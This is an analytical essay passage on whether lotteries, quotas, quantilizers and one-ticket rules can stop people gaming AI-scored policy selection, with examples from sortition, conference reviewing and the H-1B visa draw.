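Repeating the contest doesn't solve the problem. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that depends on how long people's memories are and on how many different profiles can be made to look the same. These results count against secrecy, but they cover only rules without randomness, so they don't show what a public draw would do.

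### Before or after people respond

Research on repeated decisions seems to contradict the advice to hold the draw after the deadline. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) studies a decision-maker who judges a long series of people, one at a time, and learns from the results. The decision-maker announces the odds of using each of several accept-or-reject rules. An adversary who knows the odds, but not the result of the draw, chooses who arrives next. People then alter their profiles to get accepted, and the paper considers both the case where they do so before learning which rule was drawn and the case where they do so after.

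If people respond before the draw, the adversary can force mistakes indefinitely. Suppose there are 20 rules, each of which accepts one profile, plus a 21st profile that can imitate any of the 20 and that any of them can imitate. If some profile has at least an even chance of acceptance, the adversary sends an unqualified person who has that profile or can imitate it. If none does, the adversary sends a qualified person. Either way, the decision-maker errs at least half the time, while the best of the 20 rules errs on at most one person in 20. In a version where imitation takes effort or money, the adversary can force frequent mistakes even when, as under Braverman and Garg's rule, nobody gains by gaming.

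If people learn the result of the draw before they respond, the decision-maker can predict their response. The decision-maker can also occasionally announce that the next person will be accepted whatever their profile. That person then has no reason to game the rule, so the decision-maker sees their true profile. As the decision-maker learns from these cases, the average number of mistakes per person falls towards that of the best fixed rule.

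*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improves the guarantee. With T people and N rules, its method makes at most about √(T log N) extra mistakes, the same rate as when nobody games. Ignoring constant factors, that is around 215 extra mistakes for 10,000 people and 100 rules, compared with around 1,900 under the earlier bound. If one rule is perfect and the series of people is long enough, though, randomising can't beat the known lower limit on mistakes for methods that don't use chance.

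A policy selector, by contrast, compares all its proposals at once and has one place to fill, so it can't accept everyone to see what they are really like. Its draw is also useful only while the result is unknown. If the worker knew the result of the employer's coin toss before starting, they would do whichever task paid. A selector that draws its criteria should therefore do so after submissions close.

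Organisers who repeat a contest every year could still occasionally remove the reason to game it. They could announce that one small round will be decided by a draw in which every eligible entry has an equal chance, and compare the entries with those from the usual rounds. The comparison would be imperfect, because the proposers would also have less reason to improve their policies.

### Drawing the reviewers

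Human reviewers can make private deals with proposers, a risk that AI judges mostly don't introduce. At large computer science conferences, reviewers state which papers they would like to review, and a program assigns papers based on expertise and preference. A reviewer can ask for a friend's paper and then praise it.

In 2020 Steven Jecmen and colleagues proposed limiting the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Their method finds the matching probabilities that give the best expected fit between reviewers and papers within that limit, then draws an assignment with exactly those probabilities. On data from past conferences, the method kept more than 90% of the best possible fit while limiting every reviewer's chance of getting a desired paper to 50%.

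The same method would suit a city that uses engineers to check traffic figures. If a friendly engineer could raise a proposal's chance of adoption by 20 percentage points, limiting each engineer's chance of being assigned a given proposal to 50% would reduce the expected gain from a deal with that engineer to 10 points. A 10% limit would reduce it to 2 points, but would also send more plans to engineers who know less about them.

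A limit on the probability of each individual match is weaker against groups. Under a 10% limit, a ring of five friendly engineers could have up to a 50% chance that one of them checks the plan. Jecmen and colleagues also studied limits on suspicious pairs of reviewers. They found that the general problem is computationally intractable, but that a practical special case, such as keeping two people from the same institution off the same paper, can be solved efficiently.

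### Drawing citizens

Choosing people by lot to hold an office or make a decision is called sortition, and one of its oldest uses was to prevent deals of this kind. In fourth-century Athens, officials assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, using a slotted stone called a kleroterion, so litigants could not know in advance whom to bribe. Athenians also drew lots for the Council of 500 and most public offices, but they elected their generals because they thought the work needed particular skill.

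Venice combined lots with elections to choose its head of state, the doge, from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. The Great Council drew 30 members by lot, and a second draw cut them to nine. Those nine elected 40 people, and a draw cut them to 12. The 12 elected 25, and a draw cut them to nine. The nine elected 45, and a draw cut them to 11. The 11 then elected the 41 men who chose the doge, and at least 25 of the 41 had to agree. A faction couldn't plan its bribes because it didn't know who would have a vote at the next stage. The elections in between required large majorities, which kept out people a substantial minority opposed.

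Modern citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery so that the group resembles the public. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had 99 members chosen at random and an appointed chair. It recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum.

An assembly of residents drawn by lot could act as a jury over an AI's shortlist. The AI would cut 100 proposals to ten, and the jurors would spend several days questioning the proposers and experts before choosing one. Proposers could not prepare for particular jurors, and Kohli's figures suggest that people's errors are less alike than those of AI models. A proposer who padded a plan with assurances about fairness would also have to defend them in person. But the jurors would only consider proposals that the AI had shortlisted. If the ten finalists have equal prospects, a place on the shortlist is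 worth 10 units, so the reward for gaming the AI is the same as in a threshold lottery with a 10% lottery line.

### Voting rules that leave nothing to gain

Jurors may have interests of their own and vote strategically. Someone who likes the bus lane best might rank its strongest rival last to help the bus lane win. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite each proved that if at least three options can win, any voting rule that doesn't use chance either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

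In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that involve chance. If voters rank the options without ties, a rule that never rewards misreporting must be a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or allows only two options to win. If there are at least three options and the rule must also never pick an option that everyone ranks below some other option, the only possibility is random dictatorship, in which the organisers draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice.

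Under random dictatorship, no voter has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only when it decides the result alone. But a policy that is every juror's second choice can never win, and one that is the favorite of just one juror out of 50 wins 2% of the time. The rule also doesn't stop proposers from misleading the jurors. If the 100 proposers were the voters, each would vote for their own plan, and every plan would have an equal chance of winning.

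The rules with only two possible winners are more promising. The organisers could draw two plans from the shortlist and let the jury choose between them by majority vote. With only two options, no juror gains by voting for the one they like less.

A selector could do the same with AI scores by drawing two of the 100 proposals and adopting the one with the higher score. The top scorer then wins 2% of the time and the lowest scorer never does. Under the bell curve of scores used earlier, the winner scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as under the clipped linear and softmax lotteries that made a half-unit rewording break even. Rewording is worth about 0.4 to 0.5 units to a proposer who can't foresee their rank, and at most about 0.8 to one who can. This lottery needs no slope or temperature, and organisers can explain it in a sentence.

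### Lying to get drawn

People can also game the draw that selects an assembly. Organisers usually invite a large random sample of residents, and only a small fraction volunteer. To make the assembly resemble the public, they set quotas for traits such as age and education, and sometimes for opinions, then choose among the volunteers by lot within those quotas. Organisers often rely on volunteers to report these traits themselves.

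Suppose an assembly on bus lanes has 40 seats and reserves ten for people who oppose new lanes. Of 400 volunteers, 20 say they are opposed. Each of them has, on average, a 50% chance of a seat. The other 380 compete for 30 seats, so their average chance is about 8%. A supporter who claims to be an opponent raises their chance to about 48%. The lie also takes about half a seat, on average, from the real opponents.

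Bailey Flanigan and colleagues analysed this problem in 2024. The widely used rule Leximin makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. It is very fair to volunteers with common traits, but it can give someone with a rare combination of traits a very high chance. The researchers showed that a volunteer can greatly raise their chance of selection by reporting the right combination, even when the pool is large.

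They proposed rules that instead penalise large chances of selection. A number p sets how heavy the penalty is. With n volunteers, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1−1/p). When p is 2, quadrupling the number of volunteers halves the possible gain. As p grows, the rule approaches one called Minimax, which makes the largest chance of selection as small as possible. Under Minimax, quadrupling the number of volunteers cuts the possible gain to a quarter, which is the best achievable rate.

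However, minimax can leave some honest volunteers with almost no chance of selection. In separate work that year, Carmel Baharav and Flanigan proposed a compromise called Goldilocks, which penalises both very small and very large chances. On most of the real volunteer pools they tested, the smallest and largest chances it produced were both close to the best possible.

No selection rule can remove the advantage a quota creates. In the bus-lane assembly, 20 self-declared opponents compete for ten seats, so their average chance of selection is 50% however the organisers run the draw. The organisers can reduce the temptation to lie by recruiting more volunteers from under-represented groups, or by basing quotas on traits they can check, such as age and address. Opinions are the easiest trait to fake, but on a contested policy they may also matter most.

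## Setting the amount of chance against the cost of worse policies

Every lottery described so far sometimes selects a worse policy than the top-ranked one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many proposers game, how good their policies are and whether the lottery would stop them from gaming. For rough numbers, assume that the quality of the 100 proposals in the running example follows a bell curve, and measure quality in standard deviations above the average. An average policy is at 0, a policy at 1 is better than about 84% of the proposals, and a policy at 2 is better than about 98%.

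### What a draw costs when everyone is honest

If proposers are honest and scores match quality exactly, the best of 100 proposals has an average quality of 2.5, the second best 2.1 and the tenth best 1.3. The top-score rule therefore yields 2.5 on average, a draw among the top ten yields their mean of 1.7, and a draw among all 100 yields 0. Drawing among the top ten instead of taking the top score lowers average quality by 0.8, a little under a third.

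Real scores are less accurate, so a lottery sacrifices less quality. If the scores' correlation with quality is 0.5, a proposal that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and every figure above halves. The top-score rule yields 1.25 and the draw 0.87, so the draw lowers expected quality by about 0.4. Thelwall and colleagues' best model had a correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer. If the reviewers were right, the top-score rule would yield about 0.65 and the draw about 0.45.

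### When ten proposers game

Now suppose ten random proposers each add 2 to their score without changing their policies, and the scores are otherwise accurate. The highest score among the ten will be about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 among the other 90, so one of the ten who inflated their scores wins 93% of the time.

The public still gets a fairly good policy, because the top-score rule picks the best of the gamers, and ten random proposers usually include a good one. The policy's quality averages 1.6 when a gamer wins and 3.1 when an honest proposal wins, since an honest proposal has to outscore the inflated ones. Gamers win 93% of the time, so the overall average is 0.93 × 1.6 + 0.07 × 3.1, or about 1.7.

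A draw among the top ten does worse if the gaming continues. Gamers take about six of the ten places with policies that average 0.6, and honest proposals take the other four with policies that average 2.1, so the draw yields about 1.2. If the draw deters all ten gamers, it yields 1.7, the same as the top-score rule with gaming. In this example, even complete deterrence only saves the effort that went into gaming and doesn't improve the chosen policy.

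Complete deterrence also requires that adding 2 to a score cost between about 6.5 and 9 units. Under the top-score rule, gaming is worth about 9 units to each of the ten proposers while the others do it, so they all game if it costs less than that. Under the draw, the first proposer to game would raise their chance from 1% to 7.5%, a gain of 6.5 units, so none of them games if it costs more than that. At a cost of 8 units, the draw saves the ten proposers 80 units in total. At half a unit, the cost of rewording in the earlier examples, they all game under either rule and the draw just makes the outcome worse.

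The lottery can help more if the gamers have worse policies than everyone else. This is plausible because a proposer with a strong plan has less need to game. If the ten gamers' policies average one standard deviation below the others' and gaming adds 3 to their scores instead of 2, the top-score rule yields 0.8. The lottery yields 0.6 if they keep gaming and 1.7 if it stops them.

### When one proposer can always reach the top

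Gaming might instead be rare but always succeed. Suppose one proposer with an average policy has found a trick that always produces the highest score. The top-score rule adopts that policy every time and yields 0. A draw among the ten highest scorers picks it one time in ten and otherwise picks one of the nine best honest proposals, so the draw yields about 1.6.

| Proposals in the draw | Everyone honest | One average proposal always scores highest |
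|---|---|---|
| 1 (top-score rule) | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Most of the protection comes from including the first few places in the draw. Drawing between two makes the result 0.2 worse when everyone is honest and 1.3 better when someone has the trick, so it is worthwhile if the chance that someone has the trick is above roughly one in eight. For a draw among ten, that chance must be above about one in three.

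Those thresholds fall quickly if gaming can get a harmful policy selected. If the gamer's policy is ten standard deviations below average, drawing among the top ten is better than picking the top scorer once the chance of such a gamer passes 7%. A larger pool also starts to look attractive, because when such a gamer is present, the expected result is 0.8 standard deviations above average with a pool of 20, compared with 0.6 with a pool of ten.

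So chance limits the harm from a rare gamer who succeeds, whether or not it changes that person's behaviour. Against common gaming it helps only by deterring it. If ten proposers all know the trick, they fill the pool and the draw yields 0 as well. (One proposer who can enter ten copies could do the same.)

### Looking at the top of the ranking

Organisers rarely know how many of their proposers game, but they may be able to learn how real quality changes near the top of the scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies this for best-of-N selection, in which an AI model writes N answers and a scoring model picks its favourite. The paper asks whether a bigger N can make the chosen answer worse, and if so where the decline starts and how fast it goes. Its basic formula applies equally well to proposals:

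> expected quality of the top scorer = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

Here u is a score's position in the overall distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average quality of proposals at that position. The factor N × u^(N−1) gives most of the weight to positions near 1. With 100 proposals, 63% of the weight falls on the top 1% of the distribution, so the top-score rule's performance depends mainly on the quality of proposals in that range, where evidence is scarce. A draw among the top ten spreads the weight over roughly the top 10%.

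For example, suppose scores follow a bell curve and match quality up to the 98th percentile, but proposals above that are only average and scored high through gaming. With 20 proposals, choosing the top scorer gives an expected quality of about 1.1 standard deviations above average. With 100, it gives only 0.3, because the larger field nearly always contains at least one gamed proposal. Drawing at random from the top ten of the 100 gives 1.2.

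To estimate Q, organisers need outcomes for the top-scoring proposals and for those just below them. The top-score rule never adopts the lower-scoring proposals, so their outcomes are never observed. A lottery sometimes adopts them, but a selector that adopts one policy a year would collect these outcomes very slowly.

### The price of deterring everyone

Two published results together show how much chance it would take to leave nobody a reason to game. The first is Braverman and Garg's condition that no rise in score may be worth more than what someone gives up to get it. The second is the limit that Goldberg and colleagues proved on the regret of a clipped linear lottery.

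Let scores run from 0 to 1. Raising a score by the full scale costs c, a smaller rise costs proportionately less, and winning is worth V. In a clipped linear lottery with slope w, a rise of δ adds at most wδ to a proposer's chance, which is worth Vwδ. The rise costs cδ. Nobody gains by gaming if

> V × w ≤ c, which means w ≤ c/V

With one place and many proposals, the regret is at most about 1/(4w). Using the steepest slope the condition allows gives

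> worst-case regret ≤ V/(4c)

If faking the full scale costs as much as winning is worth, the slope can be 1 and the regret is at most a quarter of the scale. If it costs a tenth as much, the slope can be only 0.1 and the formula gives a bound of 2.5 times the scale. This bound guarantees nothing, because two proposals can't differ by more than the whole scale.

A second theorem of Goldberg and colleagues shows that when the slope w is below about a half, any equally smooth rule has a worst-case regret of at least 1 − 1/n − w, where n is the number of proposals. For 100 proposals and a slope of 0.1, this lower bound is 0.89, compared with a regret of 0.99 from ignoring the scores completely.

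| Cost of faking the full scale | Steepest slope | Worst-case regret, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10V | 10 | 0.02 |
| V | 1 | 0.25 |
| V/2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| V/10 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| V/100 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

At the flatter slopes, the loss in policy quality is largest when one proposal is excellent and the other 99 are worthless, and it is smaller in most fields. With the narrow bell curve used earlier, a slope of 0.1 lowers the average quality of the chosen policy by only about a tenth of the scale, but that is most of the top-score rule's advantage over an equal draw.

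The assumption that effort rises in proportion to the score also matters. The first few points of polish probably take much less effort than the last few, and the slope has to suit the points that take the least. Regret is calculated as if the scores were accurate, but that is more reasonable when nobody has had a reason to inflate them.

Organisers may not want to deter everyone from faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, find that a planner who cares only about choosing the right recipients, and who takes faking into account, will typically pick a rule that leaves some faking in place, which places a heavy burden on applicants. If the planner also counts applicants' welfare and the wider social harm from faking, the best rule can be one under which nobody gains by faking, under a condition they identify. An earlier version, Perez-Richet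 and Skreta (2025), finds that the loss from such rules is low under some conditions on how faking works. The derivation above suggests that these conditions exclude very easy faking, at least for a selector with a single place.

Penalties can reduce the amount of chance needed. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study how to award a prize to one of several claimants when the organiser can punish the winner for a false claim, but only up to a limit. With many claimants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold, adds a fraction of those below it and draws the winner at random from the shortlist.

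Proposers below the threshold need some chance of winning so that they have a reason to be honest. Suppose a city can recover 90% of the prize from a winner who lied. A proposer who lies to get over the threshold then keeps a tenth of the prize if they win. They gain nothing by lying if honesty already gives them a tenth of the chance that shortlisted proposers have. With accurate scores and the threshold at the top ten, giving them that chance lowers expected quality from 1.7 to 0.8. If the city can recover only 60%, they need a larger chance, and expected quality falls to 0.2. Stronger penalties therefore greatly reduce the loss of quality, wherever someone can check the claims.

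Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk find that when there are few claimants, the highest claim should win, but within a restricted range. Such a ceiling might suit a call with two or three serious bidders, because claiming more than the ceiling would not improve a bidder's chances.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Some bad policies score well without anybody intending it. To limit this risk, organisers can choose the size of a draw using a guarantee Taylor proved for the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of options. According to MIRI's summary, picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of picking from the whole trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times as high.

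The proof is short. Write γ(a) for the probability of option a under the trusted distribution and h(a) for its hidden cost, meaning any harm that the score misses. The quantilizer discards the lowest-scoring options, which make up a share 1 − q of the distribution, and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. This multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q, so the quantilizer chooses option a with a probability P(a) of at most γ(a)/q. Then

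> expected hidden cost = Σ P(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ γ(a) × h(a) / q = (ordinary expected cost) / q

The argument assumes only that h is never negative, so it covers harms that nobody has thought of. No other rule can give the same guarantee and score better on average. If a rule gave some option more than 1/q times its ordinary probability, the guarantee would fail whenever all the hidden harm was in that option. A rule that keeps every option within this limit gets the highest average score by giving the highest-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

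For a selector with 100 proposals, a draw from a pool of the top m is a quantilizer with q = m/100. Its guaranteed value is the pool's average score minus 100/m times the average hidden harm across all proposals. If that harm averages 0.01 standard deviations, a pool of three gives the best guarantee. At 0.05, the best pool is about ten, which guarantees 1.2, while the top-score rule could be as bad as −2.5. At 0.2, the best pool is around 30. Hardly anyone could estimate the average hidden harm this precisely, but even a rough guess rules out some pool sizes.

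Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee depends on which way the score is wrong. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when scores may overrate options by any amount but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If underrating is also unlimited, only copying the trusted distribution is safe. If overrating is limited instead, either copying or plain maximising does better than quantilizing.

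Carey also tried the method on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a walking robot for leaning forward instead of for moving. In another, a pinball player could earn points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Human players supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per game, and the quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring demonstrations.

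In all three games, the quantilizers beat programs that maximised the flawed score, which did badly by the real measure. But the quantilizers were clearly better than programs that imitated all the human players only in the robot game, and only when they copied the top 1%. They did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave any guarantee. The programs learned from a limited number of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly, so these results test the method in practice more than they test the theorem.

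### Why strategic proposers break the guarantee

The post *When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee assumes a teacher won't leave mistakes they often make themselves out of the score, though they may forget other failures. Ordinary human behaviour then avoids most of the failures the score misses.

Proposers who game the selector reverse this relationship, which raises the average harm, and that harm is multiplied by 1/q. In the example above, raising the average hidden harm from 0.01 to 0.2 lowers the guarantee for a pool of three from 1.9 to −4.5.

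Organisers can restore some trust by choosing where the options come from. They might measure the average harm in proposals written before anyone knew about the selector, or invite some proposals from people who gain nothing if the selector picks theirs. Either source would supply fewer proposals than an open call, and probably less inventive ones. MIRI warns that the method works poorly when ordinary options tend to be either very good or very bad.

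MIRI also mentions repeated use as a weakness. Suppose two road schemes are each harmless but together cut off a hospital. If the city holds two contests in a row, each with a draw among the top tenth, it could be up to 100 times, rather than ten times, as likely to adopt one and then the other as it would be with two ordinary random choices. A selector that runs every year therefore has to score each proposal together with what the city has already adopted.

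### The loss of honest effort

A flatter rule also reduces what proposers can gain by improving their policies. Suppose a week of honest work on traffic figures would improve a proposal by one standard deviation and takes effort equivalent to 5 units. Under the top-score rule, the first proposer to do this work gains about 7 units. Others follow until eight or nine proposers are doing it and the gain has fallen to about 5. The winner's expected quality rises from 2.5 to nearly 2.8. Under a draw among ten, even the first proposer would gain less than 3 units, so nobody does the work and the winner's expected quality is 1.7. The draw therefore lowers expected quality by about 1.0, compared with the 0.8 estimated if effort is ignored.

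In the standard analysis of this problem, published by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, so a weak reward or a fixed wage can be better. This gives some support to a lottery when the score leaves out much of what makes a policy good. But the argument relies on the worker doing a reasonable amount without a strong reward. Residents who will use the bus lane probably would, but a consultancy working for a fee might not.

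*Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* makes the opposite case. In its model, where candidates really improve, a plain pass mark works better than a chance of selection that rises with quality. The rising chance gives people above a pass mark a reason to keep improving, but it also turns away some who have already done the work and discourages others lower down who would have worked to reach a fixed mark. When high-quality candidates are rarer than middling ones, these losses always outweigh the gain. The same holds when places are scarce, but with a higher pass mark. The result depends on some simplifying assumptions, such as costs that rise with the square of the improvement. The paper contrasts it with models of faking, where random rules work best.

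These findings strengthen the case for combining a draw with a pass mark on evidence that is hard to fake, because the pass mark keeps the reward for honest work. How much honest effort this preserves depends on how high the city is willing to set the pass mark, since a very high one leaves too few proposals for a draw.

### Choices that are hard to undo

The averages so far would suit a selector that makes many small choices. For a choice made only once, such as what a city builds on its only vacant site, the chance of a bad pick also matters. When scores correlate 0.5 with quality, the top-score rule picks a worse-than-average policy about 8% of the time, and a draw among the top ten does so about 17% of the time. The chance of picking a policy more than one standard deviation below average rises from 0.6% to 1.8%.

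These figures assume honest scores, and the comparison reverses if one harmful proposal has reached the top by gaming. Either way, the organisers should first check for plans that could do damage the city can't repair, and exclude them whatever their scores. If one plan in a pool of ten is that harmful, a check that catches nine out of ten such plans cuts the chance of drawing it from 10% to 1%. Any reasonable increase in the size of the pool would reduce the risk by less.

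If policies can be tested on a small scale, organisers can use a lottery to choose which ones to try instead of which one to adopt. Suppose a ministry randomly draws three of the top ten ideas for shortening hospital waits, tries each in one hospital and adopts the best. If the trials reveal true quality, and the scores again correlate 0.5 with it, the adopted idea's quality averages about 1.6, compared with 1.25 for adopting the top scorer untested.

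Trying out the three highest scorers would do better still, at about 1.8, but the loss from using chance has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2. Trials are also harder to game than text, provided the ministry collects the results itself. However, they take time and money, and noisy results would reduce the gain. Some projects, such as a market hall, can't be tried on a small scale first.

### Passing over a better policy

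*The Case Against Admissions Lotteries* (Zwick, 2021) describes how the University of Illinois admitted part of its 1970 intake to one college by lot. The draw rejected more than 800 applicants, including some of the best students in their schools. One mother complained that her family hadn't known there would be a lottery. Public anger led the university to drop the results and admit everyone it had rejected.

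Zwick explains the reaction using the political scientist Peter Stone's argument that a lottery is fair when nothing relevant separates the people with a claim to the good. When there are relevant differences, a lottery ignores them. Zwick notes that supporters of lotteries seem to feel this too, since they keep adding thresholds, extra weights and guaranteed places. Lotteries may also face legal objections in some settings. Braverman and Garg point out that applicants with identical features may have a legal right to identical outcomes.

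For a policy selector, this objection can be partly answered. Students can claim that their achievements earned them a place, but a city's duty is to give its residents a good bus lane, not to adopt any particular person's proposal. Residents can fairly ask whether the rule gives them better policies than the alternative would, allowing for how people respond to it. A lottery can pass that test even if a particular draw goes against a better proposal. It fails if proposers game the selector as much as before and none of them had a trick that got a proposal to the top of the ranking. Announcing the rule beforehand would at least address the Illinois mother's complaint.

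The other common answer is to use chance only near ties, where Stone's condition roughly holds. Goldberg and colleagues show how a smooth rule can do this. In a clipped linear lottery with slope w, if two proposals' scores differ by 1/w or more, either the better one is certain to win a place or the worse one has no chance. So if organisers treat proposals with a smaller gap as comparable, the lottery never picks a proposal while leaving out a clearly better one. With a slope of 10, the threshold is a tenth of the scale, which many people would accept as a near tie.

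Deterrence limits this answer. The steepest slope that stops all gaming is c/V, so the gap that counts as a tie must be at least V/c of the scale. If faking the full scale costs ten times what winning is worth, that is again a tenth. If it costs exactly what winning is worth, only proposals at opposite ends of the scale are far enough apart to avoid a tie. If it costs less, every pair counts as a tie.

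Organisers could keep a narrow definition of a tie and accept some gaming, but then a proposer who can reach the top at will can score far enough ahead to avoid the draw. Where gaming is easy, organisers will have to justify the lottery by how it changes what people submit and how it limits harm, because they can't honestly say that the proposals in it were equally good.

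## Stopping copies and mass entry

When a lottery picks among all qualifying proposals, a proposer can improve their odds by entering more of them, because each entry is another chance of being drawn, even if none scores higher than the rest. Under the top-score rule, exact copies gain nothing because they all have the same score. Reworded variants can still help under that rule, but only if one scores higher than the original.

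In a draw among the ten highest-scoring proposals, a proposer who fills five places instead of one wins half the time instead of a tenth, which raises the expected value of taking part from 10 units to 50. Anyone whose proposal ranks sixth or better can fill five places by submitting five copies, which push four rivals out of the pool. If the top scorer submits ten copies, the copies fill every place and the top scorer is certain to win, just as under the top-score rule.

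A plain draw among all entries is even easier to swamp. Someone who adds 900 variants to 100 honest entries holds 90% of the tickets, and each honest proposer's chance falls from 1% to 0.1%. (The quantilizer's guarantee fails too, because one person's variants now make up most of the options it samples from.) Each further variant adds less than the one before, so the most profitable number depends on the cost of a variant, c, and the value of winning, V:

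> best number of variants = √(100 × V / c) − 100

If adoption is worth 100 units and each variant costs half a unit, the best number of variants to enter is 41, which gives a 29% chance of winning. If each variant costs a hundredth of a unit, the best number is 900.

When all 100 proposers can submit multiple entries, each one's chance of winning is proportional to what they spend on entries. The draw is then a Tullock contest with r = 1, in which the proposers waste 99 units in total and each still has a 1% chance. Lowering the price of an entry doesn't reduce that total, but it raises the number of entries from about 200 at half a unit each to 9,900 at a hundredth of a unit each.

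Smoothness limits how much a proposer can gain from a higher score but not from a second entry, so it doesn't protect against copies. Under the clipped linear schedule that gave the top scorer a 13.6% chance, one exact copy raises that proposer's total chance to 25.4%.

### Several tickets for one worker

The US lottery for H-1B visas has had this problem on a large scale. The visas let employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that need a specialised degree, and Congress caps new visas at 85,000 a year, far below demand. Since 2020, employers have entered by submitting a short online registration for each worker. Until 2024, each registration counted as a separate entry, and any number of employers could register the same worker.

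In the 2023 H-1B visa draw, about 96,000 workers had 408,891 entries, more than half the total, according to *USCIS Receives Record Number H-1B Registrations* by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs the lottery, said that several dozen small technology companies had colluded. Some of the workers probably had several real job offers, which was legal, so 408,891 overstates the gaming. But the reward for colluding was large, because if one entry in four wins, having four entries instead of one raises a worker's chance from 25% to 68%.

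The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees USCIS, responded with *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), a rule under which each worker enters the draw once, however many employers register them. If a worker is picked, all of those employers may apply for the visa. Employers must give the number of the worker's passport or travel document, and may not register anyone under more than one document.

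The table gives USCIS's counts. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from *USCIS Updates for the Fiscal Year 2025 H-1B Cap Registration Process*, the 2025 figures from the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and the 2026 figures from SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*. The number of workers in 2025 is estimated from the other two figures in that row.

| Year of draw | Registrations | Workers | Registrations per worker | What was new |
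|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 758,994 | about 446,000 | 1.70 | |
| 2024 | 470,342 | about 442,000 | 1.06 | One chance per worker |
| 2025 | 343,981 | about 340,000 | 1.01 | Entry fee up from $10 to $215 |
| 2026 | 211,600 | at most 211,600 | not reported | Weighting by wage, and a $100,000 charge for many workers hired from abroad |

The change in 2024 is good evidence that people stop submitting copies when copies no longer raise the chance of selection. The numbers of workers and employers hardly changed, while registrations beyond the first for each worker fell 91%, from about 313,000 to 28,000. The fee was still $10, so price can't explain the drop. Fear of prosecution may explain some of it, since Hunton's *USCIS Releases FY2024 Cap Registration Statistics and Announces Measures to Combat Fraud* describes extensive fraud investigations and planned criminal referrals after the 2023 draw.

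The fall in 2026 must have had another cause, because hardly any worker had a second registration by 2025. Removing copies can account for only a few thousand of the 132,000 registrations that disappeared, though USCIS said the fall showed that the days of abuse were over, according to the Miami Herald. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) attributes the change in employers' behaviour to the wage weighting and the $100,000 charge together, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

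### Tickets weighted by wage

The 2026 draw was also a weighted lottery. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), which took effect in February 2026, gives four tickets to a worker whose pay reaches the highest of four wage levels and one ticket to a worker at the lowest. Hindustan Times' *H-1B lottery changes from October 1* (2026) still described the system as current in late September.

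The four levels come from official statistics and differ by occupation and area, so the same salary can be at the lowest level in an expensive city and the highest in a small town. An employer can therefore raise a worker's level without raising their pay. Commenters on the draft rule predicted that employers would choose a job code with lower typical wages, name an office in a cheaper town, or promise a salary and cut it later. One expected salaries to bunch just above the boundaries between levels, which is plausible because crossing the first boundary doubles the number of tickets.

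DHS adopted the rule unchanged and relies mostly on checks after the draw. It assesses only the full applications that employers file for workers selected in the draw, not the registrations. The job in the application has to match the one in the registration. A job in several places counts at the lowest wage level it would have in any of them. Officials can also refuse a later application that cuts the wage if they think the employer was gaming the draw. Employers may still move a real job to a cheaper town to improve its odds.

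SHRM reports that in the first weighted draw, 17.7% of selected registrations were at the lowest wage level, and 71.5% of selected workers had advanced US degrees, up from 57% a year earlier. The wage figure could reflect better-paid jobs, relabelled jobs or both. Comparing the registered job codes and towns with people's actual jobs and workplaces a year later would help show which.

### One ticket per proposer

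Copying the 2024 rule by giving each verified proposer one ticket would work less well for a policy selector, because an association is much easier to create than a passport. A developer who wants five places in the draw can have five neighbourhood associations submit versions of the same plan. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. DHS had a similar problem when commenters asked it to limit registrations per company and its affiliates. It refused, partly because it can't tell at the registration stage which companies are related.

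Organisers can make front groups less useful by assigning each lottery ticket to whoever would profit from the proposal. If five associations propose a market hall that the same developer would build, they share one ticket. This works for contracts and land, where organisers can require proposers to name who gets paid. It works less well when the gain is indirect, as when a new bus lane lets a nearby landlord charge higher rents.

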